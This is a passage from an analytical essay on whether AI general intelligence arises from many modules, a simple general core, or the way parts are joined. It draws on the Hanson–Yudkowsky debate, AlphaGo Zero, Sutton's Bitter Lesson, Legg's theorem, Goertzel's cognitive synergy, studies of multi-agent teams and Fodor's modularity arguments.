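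The argument is stronger against a brain in which each module does a complete job than against one whose modules handle subtasks, like the carpenter's tools in the previous section. A chemist needs to imagine how shapes fit together, compare quantities, follow a sequence of steps and remember which colleague is reliable. People had all of these skills before chemistry existed. A mind could develop a new science by combining existing skills in a new way, without a core that can do everything.

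On the toolbox account, though, it is surprising that people can use tools from the Stone Age to understand quantum mechanics. Remote subjects may share a lot of structure with everyday life, or people may make new tools when the old ones aren't enough. For instance, nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but mathematicians learned to calculate with one by writing symbols on paper. A toolbox that grows in this way includes a general ability, as DragonGod's ensemble did. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes this idea furthest, hypothesising that a single learning process produces most of the brain's specialised abilities.

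### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It started by playing randomly. A neural network looked at each position, gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. A search procedure used those estimates to explore how the game might continue, and found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next round of searches better, and the process repeated.

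AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, although that version had trained for several months on far more hardware. AlphaGo Zero later beat that version 100 games to 0.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. The program played better without any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, including standard opening sequences. He took Hanson to believe that accumulated human knowledge kept AI progress slow, but it had not done so here. The design had also become simpler, since earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used one for both, with no features designed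 by hand. DeepMind had not needed a market of companies to supply it with specialised parts. Finally, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than any human in about two years. Yudkowsky had mostly argued that jumps like this would come from AIs that improve their own code, but this one happened without that. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

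Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. His claim was that simple tools would not be enough, not that people had already found all of them. To change his mind, he would need evidence about how complex the strongest and broadest systems are, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays only one game, is not broad.

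Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero's breadth was limited. In principle, the same training procedure could learn any two-player game in which both players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss. But a network that had learned Go could play only Go, and few problems outside games come with exact rules and unlimited practice. Hanson's reply was less convincing about the kind of tool this was. Engineers built older game programs by combining many pieces of knowledge about the game, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned nearly all of that knowledge itself. A tool that makes thousands of specific tools unnecessary deserves more weight than another way of sorting lists. If engineers could repeat this in one domain after another, the many specific tools on which Hanson's argument relied would matter much less.

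### Whose predictions held up

Later progress in AI is a better test of their views than Go, and neither man got everything right. Hanson had thought well of CYC and expected people working on serious AI projects to want its hand-written knowledge, while Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as bogus. The leading models don't use that knowledge. Hanson also told the Jane Street audience that the contents of human heads would most likely reach computers through whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it. AI has advanced far faster than emulation, as Yudkowsky expected.

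Yudkowsky did worse at predicting how the field would develop. He thought AI systems would remain too different to share what they had learned, so improvements would stay with the team that made them. Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread, as they do in other industries. Most leading models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and engineers routinely adapt networks that others have trained. Yudkowsky also guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of that year could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. In practice, training leading models has taken enormous amounts of computing as well as better algorithms.

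Human knowledge turned out to matter more than AlphaGo Zero had suggested. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. In the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would take its knowledge from the internet, but in his scenario researchers would make it clever first. Language models instead became clever largely by learning from text.

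A fairly simple learning process therefore acquired many abilities at once, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's. But it did so by absorbing a vast amount of content, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

Some people still expect researchers to discover a far more powerful method. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revisits a scenario that Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with very little computing power builds a superintelligence in weeks or months. One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found such a method. Byrnes concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare, but points to ideas that people could have had many years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat. These cases show that obvious improvements can go unnoticed for a long time, but they are weak evidence about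 AI, because far more people have searched for better AI methods than for better suitcases.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Engineers know this view best from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin", mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper. The available computing hardly changes during a single research project, so a team makes the quickest progress by building in what people know about the problem. Within a few more years, far more computing is available, and methods that can use it perform better.

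Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by relying on massive search. The program's win dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton singled out search and learning as the general methods.

Sutton's second lesson bears more directly on modules. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", including how people think about space, objects and other agents. Hanson and Tooby could agree with that, but Sutton drew the opposite conclusion about engineering. He thought that because the complexity is endless, engineers should stop trying to build it in, and should build only the methods that can discover it. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) similarly observed that generic models that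 make better use of computing have tended to "eventually" overtake domain-specific ones.

Sutton's examples support general methods more than they support general systems. The program that beat Kasparov could play only chess, and speech recognisers could only transcribe speech. Search and learning succeeded repeatedly, but for a long time engineers applied them to one domain at a time and built a specialised system each time. If the lesson is right, it is a good reason not to write modules by hand, but it leaves open whether learning will produce a single undivided ability or many modules.

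The lesson also doesn't imply that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* counted Sutton among those who had declared that scaling was dead and AGI was not coming soon. The rapid gains of 2026 make that forecast look too pessimistic, but they don't contradict his 2019 argument.

### General intelligence as a threshold

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, made the more radical claim that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. In his account, the mechanism builds abstract models of unfamiliar situations and makes plans with any model it has built. For example, people who hear the rules of a new board game can imagine it and work out some good moves before playing. Ruthenis thought that other animals learn about a new thing only by dealing with it directly and finding out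 whether it is good or bad for them.

He compared the mechanism to Turing completeness, a computer's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. Even a very simple machine can have this property, which lets it imitate every other computer, but a machine that falls just short of it has permanent limits.

A collection of modules could lack Ruthenis's mechanism however large it grew. If a user tells a language model that a variable called "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks it to solve an equation containing that variable, the model gets the right answer, though it has almost certainly never seen the word. Ruthenis suggested that it puts the new name and number into a template for equations that it learned in training. He thought that language models might do everything this way, with templates for particular kinds of problem inside broader templates for mathematics, philosophy or literary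 criticism. Such a model would seem general to almost any tester, and would fail only when it needed a template it had not learned in training.

To invent a new field of mathematics, a system has to understand and use abstractions that nobody has seen before. Ruthenis held that any system capable of this already has the machinery for every other subject. If so, anyone who built a specialist module for truly original mathematics would have built a general intelligence.

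Turing completeness is not a very good analogy, however. Computers passed that threshold decades ago, and researchers have combined them with planning methods in many ways without getting general intelligence. Those systems could not find good models and plans efficiently, and efficiency comes in degrees.

A sudden change in what a system can do also doesn't require a new mechanism inside it. Suppose that each skill a system learns lets it pick up r further skills by itself, on average. If r is less than 1, a system that starts with one skill ends up with

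1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

skills. This comes to 2 skills when r is 0.5, to 5 when r is 0.8, to 10 when r is 0.9 and to 100 when r is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. Many small improvements in memory, speed or knowledge could each raise r a little until the system crossed the line. There would be a real threshold, as Ruthenis expects, but no single part that the system had lacked before.

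Ruthenis admitted that it would be very hard to tell from outside whether a system had the mechanism. He took the fact that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that they lacked it. That evidence no longer holds, because by September 2026 Astra had learned unfamiliar games by writing new programs as it needed them, and another OpenAI model had generated a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Either these models have the mechanism, or a system can do a good deal of original work without it.

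### A mathematical limit on simple cores

How simple could a general core be? Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result about this in 2006. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it is always right. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that if a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then

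complexity of the predictor > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that defeats it, by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next digit is 1. The result is 101010…, a very simple pattern, and the predictor gets every digit wrong.

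A program can generate the contrary sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each prediction. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be greater than n minus a constant that accounts for the reversing instruction.

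Even with unlimited time and data, a short program cannot learn every pattern of moderate complexity, which counts against an elegant universal core. But the theorem doesn't support collections of modules either. Legg also showed that a predictor of only slightly more than n bits is enough. The one he constructed runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the digits so far, rather than drawing on a library of specialists. Some of those programs never produce an endless sequence, so the predictor must include the number that do. That number accounts for nearly all of its complexity. For n = 1,000, the whole predictor needs about 1,021 bits, plus a constant.

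Defenders of a simple core can reply, as they can to the "no free lunch" theorems, that the real world requires far less. Some of Legg's other results support this reply. A program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. One short predictor can also learn every sequence for which some program, after a certain point, always reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Only sequences for which every program keeps exceeding this limit can require a complex predictor. For the hundredth digit, the limit is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. An AI can do chemistry or run a business without learning sequences like these.

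The short predictor is far too slow to use. After reading n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 4 × 4ⁿ steps in total. After 50 digits, the same machine would need around 160,000 years to make one guess. So a simple core can be very general if speed doesn't matter, but a useful one has to be fast. Legg's proof also applies to measures of complexity that include computing time, so a fast predictor must still fail on some sequences that are only slightly harder to compute than its own guesses. It therefore has to contain good assumptions about the problems it will actually be used on.

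Engineers could write those assumptions in by hand, one module at a time, or a system could learn them from data. A trained language model is a very complex predictor in Legg's sense, because its billions of weights count as part of it. The program that trained it may still be quite short. Sutton's position is compatible with the theorem because he wanted a simple method of building minds and never expected the resulting minds to be simple.

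Legg derived a further limit from the same theorem. In any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, even when it does. He estimated this level at around 1,000 bits. Developers of very general predictors would then have to rely mainly on experiments to find out how general their predictors are.

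## The view that generality comes from how the parts are joined

Some people take a middle position, that a mind needs many specialised parts but its generality comes mostly from how they work together. On this view, a collection of specialised parts would not be generally intelligent by itself, and two systems with identical parts could differ enormously in what they can do. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues instead that an "archipelago" of isolated experts would already be a general intelligence, because human intelligence also consists mainly of narrow expertise.

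### Parts that depend on one another

In the 2002 paper where he compared mental subsystems to the heart, Yudkowsky also accused AI researchers of "physics envy". Physicists have often found a single equation behind many phenomena, and he thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for a similar principle behind intelligence. Each project tried one idea as the essence of thought and dropped it when it fell short, so hardly anybody combined ideas. Later projects almost never reused the self-modifying rules of thumb from Lenat's Eurisko, for example. Researchers also favoured tools that work on their own, whereas he thought most parts of a mind would need other parts in order to work.

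He asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb to show how much cooperation a simple thought requires. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. His mind had apparently treated "triangular" as a matter of shape, turned a flat triangle into a solid, remembered that light bulbs are glass, and smoothed the edges because sharp glass cuts. This took less than a second. He offered it as an illustration, not evidence, but it shows why one module for triangles and another for light bulbs might not be enough. The modules would also have to work on the same mental image and respond to each other's changes.

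Yudkowsky also imagined engineers who don't understand addition and try to build a calculator by storing every sum. For two numbers of 32 binary digits each, they would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. A simple adding circuit does the same job with 32 copies of one small part, chained so that each copy passes its carry to the next. Each copy can only add single digits, so the circuit's ability to add larger numbers comes from how the copies are joined.

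He concluded that nobody could match general intelligence by building a separate subsystem for each kind of problem. He even suspected that specialised AI would fall short of people in most individual domains, which now looks too pessimistic, given programs like AlphaFold.

Yudkowsky predicted that engineers would build general intelligence in a different order from evolution. Evolution can't plan ahead, so each change has to be useful when it appears. If an eye required five independent genes, and a fifth of the population had each one, only one person in 3,125 would have all five. The ancestors of humans therefore had to acquire very complex, specialised brains before general intelligence. Engineers can add several parts at once, even if each is useless alone. He expected a successful project to start with all the necessary subsystems in crude form, as "a complete but imbecilic mind", and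 then to use whatever intelligence the system had to help improve its parts.

He was more right about the order than about the method. The first large language models could attempt almost anything and did most of it badly, and later ones improved on many subjects at once. But no team planned their subsystems; one training process produced whatever internal structure they have, which is closer to the single principle he had dismissed. The heart comparison also exaggerated how much the parts depend on one another. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet could still do a great deal of useful work.

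Yudkowsky later found a different fault in the paper. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that a reader, Emil Gilliam, had asked whether his design stayed too close to the human mind. He had replied that people couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. Looking back, he compared that reply to supposing a flying machine needs feathers.

### Cognitive synergy

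The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a more exact account of what the joining has to achieve in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). He thinks a general intelligence needs several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and experiences, each with its own way of learning. Any one of these learning processes will often get stuck because the number of possibilities it has to search grows too fast. He calls an arrangement in which the processes help one another get unstuck "cognitive synergy". For instance, a student who can't solve an equation may sketch two curves, see roughly where they cross, and go back to the algebra with a good first guess.

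In the formal model, each process has a controller that looks for a worthwhile next step. For every pattern P that the process might bring about, the controller estimates how well P would serve the system's goals (g) and how likely the process is to achieve P with the resources it has (e). It also has a degree of confidence in each estimate (c₁ and c₂). All four numbers lie between 0 and 1. In slightly simplified notation,

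stuckness = 1 − max(g × c₁ × e × c₂)

where the maximum is over all the patterns. If the best option scores 0.9 on all four numbers, stuckness is about 0.34. If e then falls to 0.1 and no other option is better, stuckness rises to about 0.93.

Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose each gets stuck in 30% of situations. If they always get stuck in the same ones, neither can help get the other unstuck. If they get stuck independently, exactly one is stuck in 42% of situations and both in only 9%.

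This condition is too weak by itself. A chess program and a translation program would satisfy it very well, because on almost any chess or translation problem one of them is stuck and the other isn't. Yet neither can help the other, so they are just the sort of pile that synergy should exclude. Goertzel has a second condition that does exclude them. He conjectured that, where there is synergy, a detour through process B will often cost process A much less than working alone:

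cost of putting A's problem into B's terms + cost of B's work + cost of putting the answer back into A's terms ≪ cost of A's work alone

The student's sketch meets this condition if it takes a minute and the algebra would have taken an hour. Goertzel also conjectured that modules that work well together are similar enough to translate each other's partial results with little effort, but different enough not to fail on the same problems. He expected that mathematicians could prove theorems along these lines, but he did not prove any himself.

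*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) adds the requirement that the processes be able to access one another's internal states. A team of AI agents that only exchange finished messages wouldn't meet it.

### Why a half-built system might look useless

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, applied this view to unfinished projects. They imagined that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might do hardly anything. They didn't think anyone had a real list of ten, but they expected general intelligence to depend on its components in roughly this way.

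Simple arithmetic could explain such a pattern. Suppose every task needs a certain number of the ten components, chosen at random, and the system fails if it lacks any of those. The table gives the share of tasks the system can do.

| Components in place | One per task | Two per task | Five per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 2% |
| 7 | 70% | 47% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% | 22% |
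| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column of results is close to the steady progress Hanson expects, in which each small innovation is useful when it arrives. In the last column, the first eight components bring the system to 22%, and the final two add the remaining 78%. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Goertzel is therefore about how many parts a typical task needs.

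This is a problem for the best defence of the collection view, that a modest number of tools can be combined in a huge number of ways. With 25 of the fifty tools in that example, a system could form only 12,650 sets of four, about 5% of the total. Anyone who relies on combinations to keep the number of parts small should expect most of the benefit to come only after most of the parts are built.

Goertzel and Wigmore added that a simple program written for any particular test would probably beat a half-built general system at it. One possible reason they gave is that a part which has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive results along the way. But a project on the wrong track would also lack impressive results. A better sign would be whether each new part helps more than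 the one before. In the last column the gains are about 2, 6, 14, 28 and 50 percentage points, and a team could look for that acceleration well before the system was complete.

### Stitched-together systems

In 2023, people discussing AI risk online argued that joining modules much more loosely might be enough to produce generality. A company that wanted to automate video essays, for example, could train one huge network to imitate complete videos, which at the time would probably have produced nonsense. Or it could have one program write the script, another read it aloud and a third make the pictures. Similarly, chatbots of that year often attempted illegal chess moves, but a chatbot that relayed moves from the chess program Stockfish could beat any human player.

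Supporters of stitching thought it would last even after general systems improved, because a general system that could teach itself chess would still save effort by calling Stockfish, just as people use calculators instead of practising mental arithmetic. They were right that general systems would use tools, as the leading models now do routinely. But this kind of joining extends the range of tasks a system can do without creating any synergy between its parts. A chatbot and Stockfish exchange only moves, so the chatbot gains chess but doesn't get better at planning a journey or proving a theorem.

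Another argument from the same period went further by estimating the number of parts. On this view, AGI might need about five basic kinds of neural-network building block, a few dozen standard algorithms to direct them, and one or two dozen tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. It would need several kinds of block because no single kind is good at everything. Transformers are good at working with their current input, while networks that compress what they have read into a running summary are better suited to long-term memory. Such a mixture might be within a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency, and developers who had already invested in its parts would have little reason to start again. The total is fewer than a hundred parts, whereas Hanson could imagine 100,000. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how few parts a system might need if the parts combine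 well.

### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally capable alone. This "patchwork AGI", as they call it, could arise without anyone planning the whole system. They want safeguards for such networks as well as for individual models.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A takes the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A summarises the results. They say that the group has an ability that no member has. That is true of the agents as described, but some may lack only a tool or permission to use one. If A could produce the whole report given a search engine and somewhere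 to run code, the example would show a division of labour rather than a new kind of intelligence.

Their economic argument is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the top models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would then produce many specialised agents, and progress would consist largely of better ways to coordinate them. One can accept the first step without the last, because a small, cheap model can be just as broad as a large one, only less capable. Saving money therefore explains why models come in many sizes better than why they would specialise.

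Economists have a more precise way to think about where a large system should divide. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's response to Eric Drexler's proposal to supply advanced AI as many separate services, applies what business scholars call the "make or buy" decision. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient. Hanson expected AI services to stay fairly small for the same reasons. Rohin Shah, a critic of Drexler's proposal whom Hanson quotes, expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one, because deep learning has tended to work better when one system learns a whole task than when engineers divide it into stages. Another critic objected that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services needing similar abilities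 would probably be more efficient as one system.

Agents can't buy from one another without a way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may matter as much as the agents' own skills. With a standard, engineers can adapt each of 100 agents once instead of building 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair that might need to work together. As the work needed to connect agents falls towards zero, the network could grow very quickly.

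General capability could build up slowly in such a network, or it could appear suddenly if the necessary skills were already there and somebody introduced a better orchestrator to divide up the work. A network might also manage without a central orchestrator if its agents could find one another and trade skills directly. Tomašev and colleagues would even count a network that hired people for narrow jobs as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals and did the coordinating.

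If general intelligence emerged from a network of agents, there might be no obvious moment when it arrived and no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents manage and how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The main test is sensible but hard to apply, because an agent that fails alone may succeed with more time or better tools.

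The hypothesis concerns whether a network of narrower agents will become general before a single model does, and single models have improved considerably since it was published. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model completes about half of the tasks. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Networks also benefit from better members, but the faster single models improve, the more likely it is that one of them will become general before any network does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes similar groups and markets at a later stage, in which agents that are already AGIs combine into a superintelligence, so joining them would not explain where their generality came from.

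### Does the view predict anything new?

If generality comes from how the parts are joined, changing only the way they work together should make a system much more capable. The other two views give less reason to expect this, because one attributes generality to the number of parts and the other to a single core. An experiment in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) comes close to testing this prediction. Three small language models stayed the same while an orchestrator learned to use them over five rounds of training. On exam questions from many subjects, the system's score rose from 61% to 83%, compared with 78% for the best of the three models alone. Its score rose from 69% to 94% on school mathematics, where the best model scored 90%, and from 67% to 88% on short programming problems, where the best model scored 72%.

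So the same three parts made a system that was worse than its best member at first and better than all of them later. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* by training a fairly small model to coordinate more powerful ones. The small model chose which models should communicate and wrote instructions for each, and the group beat every member on hard science and programming questions. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial system developed from this work and presents learned coordination as a way to increase capability alongside building bigger models.

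Most of these tests have questions with fairly short answers, so one model can correct another's mistakes without much coordination. Longer tasks are a harder test of how well the parts are joined. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of multi-step tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they talked to each other, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and computing budget.

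| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 57% | 35% |

The average effect across all tasks and kinds of team was almost exactly zero. The large differences fit the make-or-buy reasoning well. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while others read company filings or looked at operations, much as in the example from Tomašev and colleagues. In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

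Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The rule is rough, since office work is an exception in the table and teams barely helped with web research or command-line tasks, even though single agents did badly at both. But if it holds even approximately, joining agents will add less to any given task as the models improve, as someone who believes in a general core would expect.

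Teams were also poor at using their members' unequal skills, although patchwork AGI depends on this. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models that organised themselves did 6% to 41% worse than their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and the other members' opinions, and larger teams did so more. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested agents that had to help a customer while following a written policy. With the same simulated customer throughout, a single agent did better than a team at every level of model ability and cost much less. The team's planner couldn't see which operations the database agent had available. When the planner ordered changes to records, the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders exactly as issued. Goertzel's requirement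 about internal states would lead us to expect this kind of failure.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that well-connected specialists can learn far more efficiently than one large model, provided that each problem reaches the right specialist. They attribute the failures of existing teams largely to bad connections between agents. The experiments give this some support, but any failure could be explained the same way unless supporters specify the right connections in advance. Kim and colleagues made some progress on this by using measurements of the task, the model and the team to predict the best arrangement in 87% of held-out test cases, although their formula explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

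The view is more convincing when the parts are functions of one mind than when they are separate agents. Astra, for instance, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who believes in a general core could answer that Astra already had the ability and only needed a way to keep track of its work. But the core was the same in both set-ups, and it missed almost half of the available score when its reasoning wasn't preserved.

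## Whether a system can choose and combine its modules without already being general

Even a system with excellent modules needs an integrator to choose and combine them. If integrating them takes general intelligence, adding modules can't produce AGI by itself, because the system would have to be general before the modules were much use together. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave two well-known arguments that a mind made entirely of modules could not do this integration. Computer scientists have instead asked how well a very simple method of choosing modules can work.

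### Fodor's argument from belief

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor accepted that people have modules for jobs such as seeing and understanding speech, but he used the word more strictly than engineers do. In his *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use its current input and that database but nothing else the person knows, so philosophers call it "encapsulated". In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the part of the mind that judges their length apparently can't use the measurement.

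Fodor's first argument is that thinking cannot work like this. Slightly condensed from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), it runs as follows:

1. The central part of the mind decides what to believe.
2. Anything a person knows may turn out to bear on a belief.
3. How well supported a belief is also depends on the person's beliefs as a whole.
4. A closed module can use only its own small store of information, so it can't take account of either.
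5. Therefore the central part of the mind is not a closed module.

Fodor took his examples for the second premise from science. He wrote that botany constrains astronomy, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". Tree rings have since connected them. Rings from 774 and 775 contain a jump in radioactive carbon, which is evidence of a burst of radiation from space, probably from the Sun. The third premise is about qualities such as simplicity. Someone who can't find their keys might suppose that they left them in the car, or that a burglar took only the keys. The burglar is less plausible mainly because believing in him would mean changing so many other beliefs, and no single belief contains information about how many others would have to change.

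Everyday thinking is less thorough than science, but the argument only requires that people sometimes draw on distant knowledge, which is hard to deny. Its weak point is the assumption that modules are closed. The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied that a module might use some outside information without having access to all of it. Richard Samuels, another philosopher, pointed out that a system can have access to everything as long as it doesn't read everything. A search engine does one specialised job, yet it can draw on the whole web. Engineers can likewise give a medical model and a legal model the same database. The argument therefore rules out only a general intelligence made entirely of closed modules, which hardly anyone proposes to build.

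A module with access to a million facts still has to find the few that matter. Fodor was pessimistic that anyone would explain how people do this, and thought that the more widely a mental process draws on knowledge, the less anybody understands it. Large language models have since become good at connecting facts from distant fields, so a computer can do this kind of thinking well enough to be useful, although nobody fully understands how. But the models use one large shared store of knowledge, which fits Fodor's claim that closed modules couldn't do this kind of thinking.

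### Fodor's input problem

Fodor's second argument, from a book he published in 2000, is a problem for open modules too. Clarke explains it in *The Mind Almost Works That Way* using a mind with only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Something has to label each shape so that the right module responds to it.

If a single labeller examines all the shapes, it is less specialised than either module, so the mind's parts are not all equally specialised. If there is one labeller for triangles and another for squares, something must first send each shape to the right labeller. That sorter is either less specialised too or needs a sorter of its own, and so on without end.

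The senses could stop this regress if eyes and ears could detect every category directly, as they more or less can with triangles and squares. Fodor's counterexample was a module for detecting cheats. Tooby and fellow evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed it because people do much better on card puzzles like Wason's when the rule is about somebody taking a benefit without doing what is required in return. Before such a module can work, something has to recognise that people are making a deal. No colour or sound is common to all deals, and recognising a deal may take some knowledge of money, promises and manners. Fodor thought it very unlikely that a closed module could do this.

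Clarke objected that a general reasoner would soon be overloaded if it had to classify every situation in daily life. A customer at a used-car lot doesn't first work out that this is a place where people cheat and then decide to reason logically. That seems right, but a fast, unconscious process can still be very broad. Clarke also accepted that the mind cannot be completely modular, and argued that Cosmides and Tooby had never said it was.

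Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a router must accept a wider range of inputs than the modules it serves, not that the router must be clever. A postal sorting machine handles all kinds of mail by reading only the address. But the sender has already written that address, and people who bring problems to an AI system rarely say which module should handle them. The intelligence a router needs therefore depends on how hard it is to tell from a problem which module should handle it. *On the input problem for massive modularity* similarly concludes that modular theories face no contradiction here, and that the practical difficulty is real but affects every theory of the mind. A general core would also have to recognise a deal, although it wouldn't then have to send it to a module.

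### Modules that select their own inputs

In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, the anthropologist Clark Barrett proposed a way for modules to work without a router. A cell contains thousands of kinds of enzyme in a common pool of molecules, and nothing directs each molecule to the right enzyme. Each enzyme has a site with a particular shape and acts only on molecules that fit it. It then releases the product into the pool, where another enzyme may act on it. Barrett suggested that mental modules could similarly share a pool of information, with each module responding only to items that match its template. Modules could also attach tags to items, which would change how other modules treated them.

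In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban add the simpler example of eyes and ears. Light and sound reach both organs, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound, so the body needs no device to sort light from sound.

This answers the claim that a wholly modular mind is impossible, but it works less well as a design because the matching has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules, and each responds by mistake to 1% of the items meant for others. About ten wrong modules will then respond to every item, along with the right one, and something has to decide between them. To get down to about one wrong response per item, the engineers would have to cut the error rate to 0.1%, and cut it again whenever they added many more modules.

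Templates also match form rather than meaning. A cheat detector could respond to any item of the form "took the benefit, did not pay", but another part of the system must first describe the situation in those terms, and Fodor argued that this is the hard part. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) makes a related objection. It accepts that the model lets modules communicate, but argues that higher thought must also be sensitive to what the information means.

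Barrett and Kurzban reply that no part of the brain responds to meaning as such, and that a domain is whatever form of input a module can process. They would call a rule of logic domain-specific if it applies only to statements of the form "if this, then that". But such statements can be about chess, medicine or anything else, so a part that handled them all would be a functional subsystem rather than a part specialized for one subject. This definition of "domain" is so broad that the mind they describe can contain parts useful for every topic, which makes their disagreement with Fodor much smaller.

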